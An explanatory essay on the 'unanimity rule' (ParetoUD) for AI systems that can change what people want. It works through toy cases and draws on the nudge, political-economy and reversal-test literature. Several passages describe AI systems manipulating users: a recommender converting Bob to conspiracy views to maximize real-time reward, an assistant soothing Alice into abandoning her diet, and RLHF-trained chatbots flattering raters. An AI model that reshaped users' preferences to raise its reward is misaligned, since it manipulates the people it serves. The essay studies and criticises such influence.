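# Requiring a Person's Earlier and Later Selves to Agree: Does the Rule Block Beneficial Change?

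## What the rule says and how it is defined

The unanimity rule is a proposed test for AI systems that can change what people want. It treats a person as a series of temporal selves, each of which is the person at one time, with the preferences, beliefs and feelings they have then. Under the rule, an AI may follow a course of action only if every temporal self would judge it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Most methods in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want, learn what a person wants and then treat it as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) dropped that assumption and defined the rule formally.

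In the opening example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better, including by refusing any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells the assistant to disregard this and help her order fast food. An assistant built to do what Alice wants cannot follow both instructions. It could side with her earlier self or her later self.

A human helper could face the same difficulty, but it gets worse when the helper can change Alice. Suppose the assistant's developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned during training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly urging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she returns to her old diet without guilt and is really content. The Alice who made the original request would still be horrified by the outcome and would call the assistant's influence manipulative.

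"Do what the person wants" is an incomplete instruction here, because the assistant's behaviour helps determine what Alice will want. It could mean what she wants at the start or what she wants at the end, but either way the assistant would follow one of her selves and ignore the other. The unanimity rule is an attempt to avoid choosing between them.

### Selves and their scores

Carroll and colleagues state the rule exactly by adapting a standard model of step-by-step decisions, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states the world can be in, actions, the probabilities with which each action moves the world from one state to another, and a reward function, which gives each step a numerical score. A policy specifies what the AI does in every situation it might meet. The best policy has the highest expected total reward. An ordinary MDP has a single reward function that never changes.

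A Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, includes both the state of the world and the person's cognitive state, written θ (theta), which covers anything in the person that affects how they evaluate what happens. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the AI's actions can change the person's θ. In this model, a temporal self is a value of θ.

Each self scores every possible step, including steps that occur while the person is in another frame of mind. Health-minded Alice has a view about what the assistant should do for relaxed Alice, and vice versa. But a self cannot directly score the change from one self to another. R_θ depends only on the state of the world, the AI's action and the next state of the world, so a self that objects to being changed can express this only by giving a low score to the action that causes the change. Carroll and colleagues list this among the limits of their model.

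They also leave open what the scores measure. They informally define a person's reward function at a given moment as whatever the best available reward-learning technique would produce if applied to the person then. Such techniques pick up moods, biases and false beliefs along with considered preferences. A change of reward function may therefore reflect a change of values, or only that the person has eaten or learned something new. The authors would generally prefer not to count the effects of eating or new information as changes of reward, but they doubt that anyone can reliably separate these effects from other changes.

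Their simplest example shows that the best policy can depend on whose scores count. At each step, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. Natural Bob gives 10 points to each step of inaction and −100 to each step of conspiracy content. Conspiracist Bob gives −100 to inaction and 100 to the content. The example runs for three steps, starting with natural Bob. If each step is scored by whichever Bob is present, showing him conspiracy theories throughout earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points, while leaving him alone earns 30. An AI that maximizes this total will therefore convert him. If natural Bob scores all three steps, the same policy earns −300.

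Writing θ into the description of the world and going back to a single reward function does not solve the problem, because someone must still decide whose evaluation that function contains.

### The test and the choice among policies that pass

For a policy π and a self θ, let EU_θ(π) stand for the expected total reward of π as θ judges it. To calculate it, add up R_θ over all the steps and average over the ways events might turn out. One self's scores supply the whole sum, whoever the person happens to be at each step. The standard of comparison is the inaction policy, π_noop, under which the AI takes a "no operation" action every time. (What counts as doing nothing is itself open to dispute.) A policy π has the property of unambiguous desirability, or UD, if

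EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every self θ in Θ,

where Θ is the set of all the selves in the model. A single self that ranks π below the default is enough to exclude it, so each self holds a veto. Ties pass. The inaction policy always passes, since every self finds it exactly as good as itself.

UD separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones but does not determine which acceptable policy to follow. To narrow the choice, Carroll and colleagues add Pareto efficiency, a concept from economics. A policy that passes UD is Pareto efficient if no other passing policy scores at least as high with every self and higher with at least one. Their full objective, ParetoUD, is to find a policy that meets both conditions.

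Invented numbers for Alice illustrate the two parts. Each score is the total that Alice's earlier or later self expects from a policy, relative to the default.

| What the assistant does | Health-minded Alice | Relaxed Alice | Passes UD | Meets ParetoUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Refuses to order fast food | +6 | −4 | No | No |
| Soothes her worries and orders it | −8 | +7 | No | No |
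| Suggests a healthy recipe now and then | +1 | +1 | Yes | No |
| Finds healthy meals she enjoys as much | +3 | +2 | Yes | Yes |

Each Alice vetoes the other's favourite policy. Of the three policies that remain, the last is better than the other two on both sets of scores. If the assistant could neither suggest recipes nor find such meals, only inaction would remain, and ParetoUD would select it.

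The calculation compares each Alice's score for one policy with her own score for another, never with the other Alice's score. Multiplying all of relaxed Alice's scores by a hundred would therefore leave every verdict in the table the same. Carroll and colleagues regard avoiding comparisons between selves as the main advantage of going no further than Pareto efficiency. The drawback is that when several policies are efficient, ParetoUD provides no basis for choosing among them.

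Their example of a career choice illustrates this. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI can talk Taylor into either career or do nothing. The self who has become a cook ranks cooking first, the self who has become a teacher ranks teaching first, and the undecided self rates the two equally. All three agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome. Talking Taylor into either career therefore passes UD, even though it changes what Taylor wants. Inaction also passes but is not Pareto efficient, since every self would gain from either career. ParetoUD therefore requires the AI to intervene but allows it to choose either career.

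Kanwal and Tran (2026) wrongly claim in *Constructive Alignment* that inaction always meets ParetoUD because it leaves the person's reward function unchanged. Inaction always passes UD, but it can fail the efficiency half of ParetoUD, as Taylor's case shows. Inaction also doesn't keep the person's reward function fixed. In a DR-MDP, people may keep changing without the AI's influence, which Carroll and colleagues call the natural reward evolution.

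Kanwal and Tran's claim that the rule would often recommend inaction in practice is better supported. Carroll and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after comparing eight objectives, including ParetoUD, on five toy problems. ParetoUD selected the default in four of them. In the fifth, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. Under ParetoUD, the AI makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so he drinks two. Carroll and colleagues mark that result as hard to assess. They call ParetoUD "overly conservative" and suggest that people may not want to use it in practice.

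### Which selves have a veto, and over what

The set Θ contains every self that could come about. Carroll and colleagues call a self reachable if it has a nonzero probability of occurring at some step under some policy. That policy need not be sensible or be the one under test, and the probability can be tiny.

Conspiracist Bob is reachable because the AI could show Bob conspiracy theories, so he has a veto over every policy, including those under which he would never exist. Suppose the AI could also recommend a good newspaper, which natural Bob would enjoy and conspiracist Bob would loathe. Reading it would do nothing to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The recommendation still fails UD because conspiracist Bob would object to it, even though only a different and worse policy would have produced him. The more ways an AI has of altering a person, the more reachable selves there are, and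 the harder it becomes for any given policy to pass.

To keep the analysis simple, Carroll and colleagues count only the selves that some policy could produce. This probably excludes a perfectly informed Alice who has thought through every consequence of her diet. Including such a self would make UD stricter, because one more self could veto a policy. It would also make Pareto efficiency easier to meet, because a rival policy would have to satisfy one more self to count as an improvement.

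Each self judges the policy as a whole. A self may detest the first month of a plan and still rank the plan above inaction if, by its own scores, the later months make up for it. Each self also judges the policy by its expected value, before the outcome is known. Suppose a policy has a nine in ten chance of being worth 10 points more than inaction to some self, and a one in ten chance of being worth 50 points less. The expected gain is 9 − 5 = 4 points, so that self doesn't veto the policy, even though one time in ten it ends up far worse off than under inaction. Carroll and colleagues describe UD as guaranteeing no harm to any self, but the guarantee covers only what each self can expect from the policy, not the actual outcome.

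### Approval, absence of objection, and agreement before and after

Three different requirements are easy to confuse when describing the rule: that every self approves of the policy, that no self objects to it, and that the selves before and after the change agree. They often lead to the same verdict.

The idea of requiring a person's agreement both before and after a change comes from a debate about nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, considers a test that counts a nudge as legitimate if the person, asked under idealized conditions, would be happy with it both before and after it takes effect. He then revises the test so that the earlier and later selves each also give weight to the person's other selves. Carroll and colleagues present UD as a generalization of Pettigrew's proposal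 from single nudges to AI policies that run over many steps. They also credit individual rationality, the condition in game theory that no party to a deal would prefer to pull out.

The generalization also counts reachable selves, including those the assistant could have brought about but did not. Suppose Alice's assistant could introduce her to rock climbing. She likes the idea now, and the climber she would become is delighted with it, so the selves before and after agree. But the assistant could instead have shown her videos of climbing accidents until she was terrified of heights, and she would then rank climbing below the default. Because this terrified Alice is reachable, the introduction to climbing fails UD, even though both of the selves who would actually live through it favour it.

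Approval and absence of objection are harder to tell apart. The two requirements are the same if every self scores every policy and approves of any policy it scores at least as high as the default, because a self then objects only to policies it scores lower. They differ when a self has no opinion, and so neither approves nor objects.

Pettigrew says a person can lack a preference between options either because they have considered them and settled on roughly equal utilities, or because they haven't considered them and so have no utilities for them yet. Suppose Alice has thought about climbing and is exactly indifferent between the assistant's plan and the default. Her two totals are equal, so the inequality in the definition of UD holds and she has no objection. She also approves of the plan if approving means finding it at least as good as the default, but not if it means preferring it.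 The stronger meaning would make the rule unworkable, because even inaction would fail when no self prefers inaction to inaction.

Now suppose that Alice has never thought about climbing. She has no totals to compare, so it is neither true nor false that she scores the plan at least as high as the default. No self objects to the plan if the other selves are content, but not every self approves of it. The earlier and later selves also do not agree in the sense of both being happy with the plan, because the earlier Alice has no attitude to it, however glad the later Alice is.

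The DR-MDP cannot represent an Alice who has not yet formed a view about climbing. By assumption, R_θ assigns a number to every step, and a technique for learning rewards would produce some number for climbing whether or not she had a view about it. She would count as approving if the resulting total came out slightly above the default, and would have a veto if it came out slightly below. UD formally requires every self to find the policy at least as good as the default, so for a self that has not yet formed a view, the verdict depends on how someone chose to fill in the missing number.

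## The case for requiring every self to agree

The main argument for the unanimity rule is that any narrower test can let an AI turn a person into someone who approves of what it did. Economists, lawyers and philosophers had already encountered this problem in the debate about nudges.

### Approval before and after a nudge

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized nudging in *Nudge* (2008), where they held that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". A cafeteria that lists fruit above chocolate meets this test if its customers, on reflection, want to eat healthily. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein compares such nudges to a GPS device, which picks a route to the destination the driver has chosen. He admits that they are paternalistic. The test is meant to limit what a paternalist may do by making the chooser's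 judgment count instead of the planner's.

But the test does not specify when the chooser should judge. Often this makes no difference. In one of Sunstein's examples, Edna thinks joining her university's retirement plan is a terrific idea but never gets around to it. She would have welcomed automatic enrolment beforehand, and she is glad of it afterwards. Jonathan is a harder case. He likes talking on the phone while driving until vivid warnings put him off, and afterwards he cannot imagine why anyone would do it. Mary is harder still, because she has no view about health insurance until someone enrols her in a plan, and then she prefers whichever plan was the default, cheap or expensive.

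Mary approves of either default when asked afterwards. Sunstein concludes that the test still rules out some nudges (a redesigned cafeteria fails if the customer turns out to dislike the salad) but can't determine which of Mary's two plans is better. To decide, he would examine her welfare directly or look at what informed people pick when they must choose actively. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same problem in decisions that transform a person's life. People might be happy whichever way they chose, so their own judgment doesn't single out one answer.

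Asking people for approval afterwards has a worse problem than indeterminacy, because a nudge can itself cause them to approve of it. In *Agentic preferences*, Fabian and Dold (2022) attribute to Paul and Sunstein (2019) the view that a nudge is acceptable as long as the people nudged assent to it later. They object that this permits manipulation, and give the example of smaller plates in cafeterias. Advocates say that large plates create an optical illusion that makes people take too much, and that diners are just as satisfied with less. But people also treat the size of a plate as a sign of how much it is normal to eat. The small plate may therefore have introduced a bias where there was none, and the diners' later satisfaction cannot show whether it did.

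Pettigrew also considers a bigger decision. Suppose he is inclined to remain child-free and the government nudges him into adopting. He will come to greatly value bringing up that particular child, so he will approve of the nudge. He might approve just as much if the government had used subliminal messages or emotional blackmail. His before-and-after test rules the nudge out because the child-free Pettigrew would refuse. The test is hypothetical, so it applies even though nobody could really ask him in advance, since many nudges stop working once people notice them.

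A nudge happens once, but an AI assistant may act on a person thousands of times. Suppose a news app leads a reader through five outlooks, each a little more extreme than the last, and the reader is happy with every move both just before and just after it. The before-and-after test passes each move when applied to one at a time, yet the reader who first opened the app may still be appalled by the fifth outlook. UD blocks this route because every self scores the whole policy, so the first reader's score covers the fifth outlook however gradually the app gets there.

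### How long it takes for converting Bob to pay

Bob's case shows how an AI could manufacture approval without anyone intending it. The AI converts him because its objective is what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, under which Bob scores each step by the preferences he has at the time.

If the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories throughout, natural Bob scores the first step at −100 and conspiracist Bob scores every later step at 100, for a total of 100(H − 2) over H steps. Leaving Bob alone earns 10H.

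| Horizon | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Conversion gives the higher total when 100(H − 2) is greater than 10H, which is true when H is three steps or more. Natural Bob's objection counts only on the step before he disappears, while Conspiracist Bob's satisfaction counts on every step after that, so with enough steps it will outweigh an objection of any fixed size. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two selves and a change that cannot be undone. If the changed self's long-run average score is higher than the best average available without the change, then making the change scores higher on real-time reward once the horizon is long enough. Bob can change back, so the theorem does not strictly cover him, but the sums work in the same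 way.

The obvious fix, shortening the AI's planning horizon to two steps, would protect Bob but may expose others to bad influence that brings immediate benefits and does harm later. In another of the toy problems, a misleading headline pleases a reader for one step, then leaves them disillusioned with everything the system recommends. An AI that plans one step ahead will choose the headline, while one that plans further ahead will avoid it. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait.

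Approval after the fact does worse than real-time reward. Suppose that only the last Bob's scores count. Carroll and colleagues call this objective final reward, and it corresponds to asking people only after a nudge. Under it, converting Bob scores higher than leaving him alone even over a single step. If the AI shows Bob the content, he ends as a conspiracist and gives that step 100 points. If it leaves him alone, he ends as natural Bob and gives the step 10.

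These objectives matter in practice because common training methods come close to them. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Recommender systems trained this way usually count each click as the user makes it, which resembles real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots on people's ratings, relies on what raters think after reading the answer. Carroll and colleagues compare this with final reward and suggest that it could help explain why chatbots flatter people.

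Trusting the earlier self alone would save Bob, but it fails in other cases. In a problem that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if poetry would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him. If he does become a poet, he will hate it. An AI that follows the initial Derek's scores pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though Derek the poet scores each step of that life at −10. The same objective can also trap people. If the AI first learns Bob's preferences when he is already a conspiracist, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he drifts back to his natural state, it will convert him again.

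The unanimity rule protects both Bob and Derek. If a policy shows Bob conspiracy content on k of the H steps, natural Bob scores it at 10(H − k) − 100k, or 10H − 110k. He scores inaction at 10H, so he vetoes the policy whenever k is 1 or more. Lengthening the horizon makes no difference, because conspiracist Bob's gains never enter natural Bob's total. In Derek's case, the later self, the unhappy poet, has the veto.

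### The advantages of giving each self a veto

The cases of Derek and Bob illustrate the protection that Carroll and colleagues put first, which is that no self expects to do worse with the AI than without it. The researchers point out that each of the seven other objectives they compare can select a policy that at least one self ranks below inaction, meaning that this self would prefer that the system had never existed.

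Real-time reward can even favour a policy that every self opposes. Carroll and colleagues construct a person with two selves. The first gives 5 points to inaction and 0 to being influenced, while the second gives 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction by 5 points, but influence brings about the second self, who gives more points to both options. Over three steps, leaving the first self alone earns 15 points. Influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so an AI maximizing real-time reward chooses that policy. Scored by either self alone, the policy earns 10 points less than inaction, and either self's objection is enough for the unanimity rule to exclude it.

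Some people would defend the AI here because they think the second self has a better life. That defence needs the two selves' scores to be on a common scale, and the unanimity rule does not. Bob's case shows how much can depend on the scale. If we add the two Bobs' totals over three steps, conversion gets −300 + 300 = 0. Leaving him alone gets 30 − 300 = −270, because conspiracist Bob scores it at −100 a step, so conversion wins. If we multiply all of natural Bob's scores by ten, which does not change his preferences, conversion gets −2,700 and leaving him alone gets 0. Without some reason to prefer one unit to the other, the sum has no definite answer. Under the unanimity rule, natural Bob vetoes conversion on either scale.

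The same feature removes one incentive to exaggerate, because under the unanimity rule a self that already objects gains nothing by objecting more strongly. A defender of real-time reward might say that natural Bob would have scored conversion far below −100 if it were really so bad. Carroll and colleagues answer that conspiracist Bob could then raise his own scores to match, natural Bob could lower his further, and the contest would never end.

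Under the unanimity rule, the designer also does not have to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate. The alternatives in the nudge debate all require some such judgment. Sunstein turns to a direct inquiry into welfare. Fabian and Dold want planners to rely on "agentic" preferences, which people arrive at by trying out an identity, noticing how it feels and adjusting. Someone who hopes to be an astronaut but skips every gym session and loves the course in astrochemistry may discover that a research job suits them better. Preferences with that history may well deserve more authority than others. But a designer who relied on them would have to decide which of Bob's preferences had such a history, and a mistake would mean following the wrong Bob's preferences. The unanimity rule requires only each self's ranking of the policy against inaction. This helps because the designer cannot tell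 from the numbers alone which self to trust. Another of the toy problems has exactly Bob's numbers and a much more sympathetic story.

The last argument comes from game theory's individual rationality condition, also called the participation constraint. People generally will not sign or stick to an arrangement that leaves them worse off, so the designer of an auction or contract has to give each of them a reason to take part. By analogy, the AI's policy is a deal among a person's selves, and if they do not agree, the AI does nothing.

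The selves need the constraint more than ordinary parties do. An unhappy employee can resign, but Natural Bob cannot leave, because by the time the AI has finished with him he is a conspiracist who wants to stay. The poet Derek cannot refuse a plan that began before he existed. The rule gives such selves the protection that other people get from being able to leave. But the analogy is weaker in another respect, because the parties to a contract exist whether or not they sign it, whereas an AI's policy helps determine which selves will exist. Game theory explains why it is sensible to give every party a veto, but not who should count as a party, so granting a veto to selves who will never exist needs a separate defence.

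### When every self wants the AI to step in

So far the unanimity rule has only blocked changes, but it also allows some that a ban on changing people's preferences would prevent. In Taylor's choice of career, the undecided Taylor and the later selves who become a cook or a teacher all rank staying undecided last. A ban would leave Taylor stuck there, while the unanimity rule lets the AI argue for either career.

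Beneficial influence is often the purpose of a system, and Carroll and colleagues give educational assistants and therapy chatbots as examples. They therefore wanted a standard for acceptable influence that didn't require first settling what makes influence legitimate. In Taylor's case, the agreement of all three selves makes the influence acceptable.

The agreement is fragile. Suppose the cook comes to regard teaching as slightly worse than indecision. The cook's veto then rules out teaching, although the undecided Taylor still rates the two careers equally. If the teacher feels the same way about cooking, both careers are ruled out and Taylor stays undecided, even though each career had the support of the undecided Taylor and one future self. The rule also gives selves a reason to invent objections, although they gain nothing by exaggerating the strength of real ones. If the AI simply asked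 each Taylor for scores, the cook could falsely claim to find teaching worse than indecision, which would leave cooking as the only career.

Taylor's case also shows that unanimity does not remove the indeterminacy that Paul and Sunstein found. Asking the earlier self as well as the later one helps when the earlier self has a preference, as the child-free Pettigrew does, but Taylor is undecided and has no preference that would settle the matter. Taylor's earlier and later selves would both approve of whichever career Taylor chose, so something other than unanimity has to decide between the careers.

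### ParetoUD and seven other objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared the eight objectives on five toy problems and marked each result as desirable, roughly desirable, undesirable or hard to assess. Four of the problems are the cases of Bob, Derek, the reader of misleading headlines, and Charlie and his drinking water. In the fifth, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. The table below gives the marks for the self each person starts with, such as natural Bob or tired Diana.

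| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek | Reader | Diana | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self present at each step | Undesirable | Desirable | Desirable | Hard to assess | Roughly desirable |
| Final reward | The last self | Undesirable | Undesirable | Desirable | Hard to assess | Roughly desirable |
| Initial reward | The first self | Desirable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Roughly desirable | Hard to assess |
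| Natural shifts reward | The selves who would have existed without the AI | Desirable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Roughly desirable | Hard to assess |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self present at each step, with influence forbidden | Desirable | Desirable | Desirable | Roughly desirable | Roughly desirable |
| Myopic reward | The self present now, for the next step only | Desirable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Roughly desirable | Undesirable |
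| Privileged reward | One self picked by the designer | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Hard to assess |
| ParetoUD | Every self | Desirable | Desirable | Desirable | Roughly desirable | Hard to assess |

Of the objectives that don't rely on the designer to pick the right self, only ParetoUD and constrained real-time reward avoid an undesirable result altogether. The cases of Bob and Derek have already illustrated why the others fail. Real-time and final reward let a changed self's reward justify the change. Initial reward ignores the later selves who have to live with the outcome. Natural shifts reward also fails, though it seems more promising because it consults the selves a person would have become without interference. Without interference, Derek remains an ambitious man who writes no poetry, so the AI consults that self and pushes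 Derek into the life he will hate.

This is a good record for ParetoUD, but it does not show that requiring unanimity is better than forbidding influence. Constrained real-time reward is nearly a plain ban on influence, since it permits only policies under which a person's selves develop just as they would have without the AI. Among the five cases, it differs from ParetoUD only in Charlie's, where it chooses inaction and is rated better. The argument for preferring unanimity therefore rests on cases like Taylor's, which is not one of the five.

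The marks also reflect the judgment of the people who designed the problems. Carroll and colleagues warn that readers may disagree with the marks and should not treat them as ground truth. Where an objective allows several policies, they show the one that seems least desirable, which makes the grading strict. They also built the problems to expose failures, so the number of bad marks an objective receives doesn't measure how often it would go wrong in real use. The comparison does show that each of the other objectives except the ban can go wrong in very simple circumstances, and that requiring unanimity would have prevented the failures in Bob's and Derek's cases.

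### Why unanimous approval may not be enough

Under ParetoUD, the AI frightens Charlie into aiming for three units of water a day, so that he drinks the two he originally wanted. He is more anxious and still drinks one unit less than his target, as he always has. The AI could also have frightened him into aiming for four.

By the scores that Carroll and colleagues give, all three Charlies rank the AI's policy above inaction, so none of them vetoes it. The Charlie who wants two units gives −1 to a day on which he drinks one and 0 to a day on which he drinks two, so for him the policy gains a point on every day after the first. The Charlie who wants three gives −5 to a two-unit day, but he would give a one-unit day an even lower score because it is further from his target. The Charlie who wants four prefers two units to one for the same reason.

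Charlie's anxiety does not affect the comparison between policies. Carroll and colleagues build his score from two parts, his disappointment at missing his target and a penalty for how much he worries. Charlie scores −1 when he wants two and drinks one, and −5 when he wants three and drinks two, though he is one unit short both times. If equal shortfalls disappoint him equally, worry accounts for the other 4 points. But the anxious Charlie subtracts this penalty when he scores any policy, even the one under which the AI leaves him alone and he never becomes anxious. The penalty therefore lowers both of his totals by the same amount and cannot change which is higher. The original Charlie scores the days ahead with his own calm reward function, so worry does not appear in his totals.

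Judged by Charlie's preferences at the time, ordinary life is worth −1 a day, and life under the AI's policy is worth −5 a day once the anxiety has set in. An AI maximizing real-time reward therefore leaves him alone. So real-time reward, the objective that converts Bob, does better in Charlie's case than the objective that protects Bob.

One step in the published result depends on how Charlie feels about drinking too much. If the AI raised his target to four, he would drink three units. The two more anxious Charlies would like that even better, so only the original Charlie could veto it, and he would do so only if he thought three units worse than one. If he minded a unit too many as much as a unit too few, his totals would tie, and ParetoUD would allow the AI to frighten him even more.

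Carroll and colleagues call the Charlie example implausible, but Pettigrew describes a more natural case with the same structure, as an objection to his own before-and-after test. Suppose he now values both parenthood and the child-free life highly, and parenthood slightly more. If he becomes a parent, he will value parenthood far less than he does now, and the child-free life less still. In invented numbers, he now gives parenthood 10 and the child-free life 9, and as a parent he would give them 2 and 1. Both selves rank parenthood first, so a nudge towards it passes both his test and UD. Yet the nudge takes him from a life he would have rated at 9 to one he rates at 2.

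A defender of the rule can reply that the drop from 9 to 2 means nothing unless the two selves use the same scale, and that the parent himself would not go back. That reply is consistent, but it commits the defender to saying that nothing went wrong for Charlie either, provided each Charlie prefers two units to one. Most people would want to know that the AI had made him anxious before agreeing to that. Counting this kind of harm requires comparing how one self fares with how another would have fared. Pettigrew accepts such comparisons in his own theory, which gives each self a weight. The unanimity rule doesn't use them, so it can protect Bob whatever units his two selves use, but it also leaves out the harm to Charlie.

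## The charge that the rule favours whatever already exists

The scores that let natural Bob veto his own conversion also apply to Diana, but many people would want her AI personal trainer to influence her. A nudge to exercise leaves her energized, and inaction leaves her tired. Tired Diana gives 10 points to each step of inaction and −100 to each nudge. Energized Diana gives −100 to inaction and 100 to a nudge, and she wants to be nudged even when she will be tired.

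### Why the trainer may never nudge

If the trainer nudges Diana on n of H steps, tired Diana's total is 10H − 110n, just as natural Bob's was for n steps of conspiracy theories. Energized Diana's total is

−100(H − n) + 100n = 200n − 100H.

Under inaction, n is zero and the totals are 10H and −100H. Each nudge takes 110 points from the tired self's total and adds 200 to the energized self's. If the steps are the seven days of a week, one nudge changes the tired self's total from 70 to −40 and the energized self's from −700 to −500. Tired Diana vetoes it, as she vetoes every policy with n above zero.

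Any loss to tired Diana is enough for a veto, so a larger benefit to energized Diana would not prevent one, and neither would making the nudges rare. A trainer that nudged with a probability of one in a thousand would still lower tired Diana's expected total by 0.11 points a step.

Tired Diana keeps this veto even when Diana is not tired. Suppose Diana is already energized and asks for the next nudge. If the trainer continues, she will stay energized and want every nudge she gets. The unanimity rule still forbids them all, because tired Diana is reachable, since she would come back if the trainer stopped. So the trainer has to stop, which brings back tired Diana, the only self who wanted it to stop.

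Carroll and colleagues use Bob and Diana to argue that scores alone cannot settle which influence is good. They imagine an AI that starts at random in one of the two situations. If it should side with natural Bob and with energized Diana, no single formula applied to the scores can get both cases right, because the scores are the same. Any rule that relies only on the scores has this difficulty, including unanimity. The researchers are also unsure that nudging Diana would be right, since she might reasonably want to be left alone. But the unanimity rule settles every such conflict in favour of the default, so its results depend heavily on what the default is.

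### Making nudges the default

Suppose the default is a fitness programme that nudges Diana at every step, and the AI decides whether to switch some of the nudges off. Her scores are unchanged. Energized Diana now expects 100H from the default and 200n − 100H from a policy with n nudges, which is less than 100H unless n equals H, so she vetoes leaving out even one nudge. Tired Diana could previously forbid the first nudge, but now she cannot stop any of them.

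The same thing happens when the default is in between. If the default contains m nudges, tired Diana accepts any policy with m or fewer and energized Diana accepts any policy with m or more, so only policies with exactly m nudges pass. Here are three defaults over ten steps.

| Nudges in the default | Numbers tired Diana accepts | Numbers energized Diana accepts | Numbers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
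| 0 | 0 | 0 to 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 to 4 | 4 to 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 to 10 | 10 | 10 |

Pareto efficiency, the other half of ParetoUD, cannot resolve the disagreement. Any change in the number of nudges helps one Diana and hurts the other, so every number from 0 to 10 is efficient, and the default alone determines the outcome.

Because Bob has the same scores, his protection also depends on the default. If the default were a news feed that showed him conspiracy theories every day, conspiracist Bob would veto removing them.

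One of the published results also depends on the choice of default. In the problem of the misleading headlines, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default because they expect a recommender based on upvotes would show it, though they call the choice somewhat arbitrary. ParetoUD then selects news, which they mark as desirable. But a reader who is not yet disillusioned scores clickbait above news, so if clickbait had been the default, that reader would have vetoed a switch to news.

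### The same complaint in political economy

In *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962) gave the classic case for letting every citizen veto a collective decision. They describe several owners who drill for oil in one shared pool. Each loses when the others pump too much, so all may want a common limit. But if a majority sets the quotas, an owner with more modern equipment may get a quota that suits everyone except him. Only a unanimity requirement guarantees that nobody bears costs that others have voted to impose.

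Some early reviewers objected that so much emphasis on unanimity would preserve the status quo. Pareto efficiency has drawn a similar complaint. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that a society can be Pareto efficient while some of its members starve, as long as feeding them would make the rich worse off. Likewise, efficiency gives no reason to object to any of the defaults in Diana's ten-step table.

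Buchanan and Tullock describe economists who use the Pareto standard as approving of changes that harm nobody and making no judgement about any others. This limits how far the standard favours whatever already exists. But when Diana's selves disagree, an AI must either nudge her or not, and the unanimity rule requires it to follow the default, even where these economists would make no judgement.

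The political scientist Douglas Rae (1975) took the objection further. He traced the ideal of deciding by universal consent from John Locke to Buchanan and Tullock, and concluded that it is logically unattainable because people cannot escape being vulnerable to one another's authority. Diana's case fits that conclusion. If the nudges go ahead, tired Diana has not consented to them, and if they don't, energized Diana has to live with a policy she rejects. Both can veto departures from the default, but this does not mean that both have consented to it.

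A defender can accept this and reply that the unanimity rule was only meant to limit what the AI does to Diana, and that the AI did not cause her tiredness. This position is coherent, but it values the default because the AI did not cause it, and gives no reason to think the default is good for her.

### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to check whether someone has a reason for preferring the existing state of affairs. They define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Their evidence includes a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 percent chose to keep what they had, and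 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group was getting. In the other group, 58.3 percent kept their unreliable service and 5.8 percent chose the reliable one.

The test applies when someone thinks that raising some quantity would be bad. If they think lowering it would also be bad, they owe an explanation of why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it. Most levels don't have this advantage, so it would be a coincidence if the present one did.

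When the default is four nudges, the unanimity rule blocks a change to either three or five. If the default had been five, the rule would have blocked a change to four. As a judgment about how much nudging is good for Diana, the rule fails the reversal test badly, because nothing in her scores makes four special.

The defender again answers that the rule limits what the AI may do and is not a claim about what is best. Bostrom and Ord's test is compatible with this answer, because it concerns whether a change would have good consequences, and they explicitly set aside moral constraints on how anyone may bring the change about. So the test does not refute the unanimity rule, but it does mean that a defender cannot cite the rule's verdict as evidence that Diana is better off without the nudges.

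Bostrom and Ord also accept that there can be good reasons to stay put. One is the trouble of switching, which may lead a country to keep inferior units of measurement. In Diana's example this isn't a separate reason, since the scores are supposed to cover everything she cares about. Risk is a more promising reason. An AI may misjudge what a person wants, and a person it has changed by mistake may not want to change back, so nobody will complain about the error. But inaction can hide mistakes too. If the trainer leaves Diana alone, she stays tired, gives each step 10 points and never complains about the exercise she missed. Bostrom and Ord reply to the argument from risk that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains. The losses may well be greater when an AI has great power over what people want, but someone has to show this case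 by case, and the unanimity rule doesn't weigh expected losses against gains.

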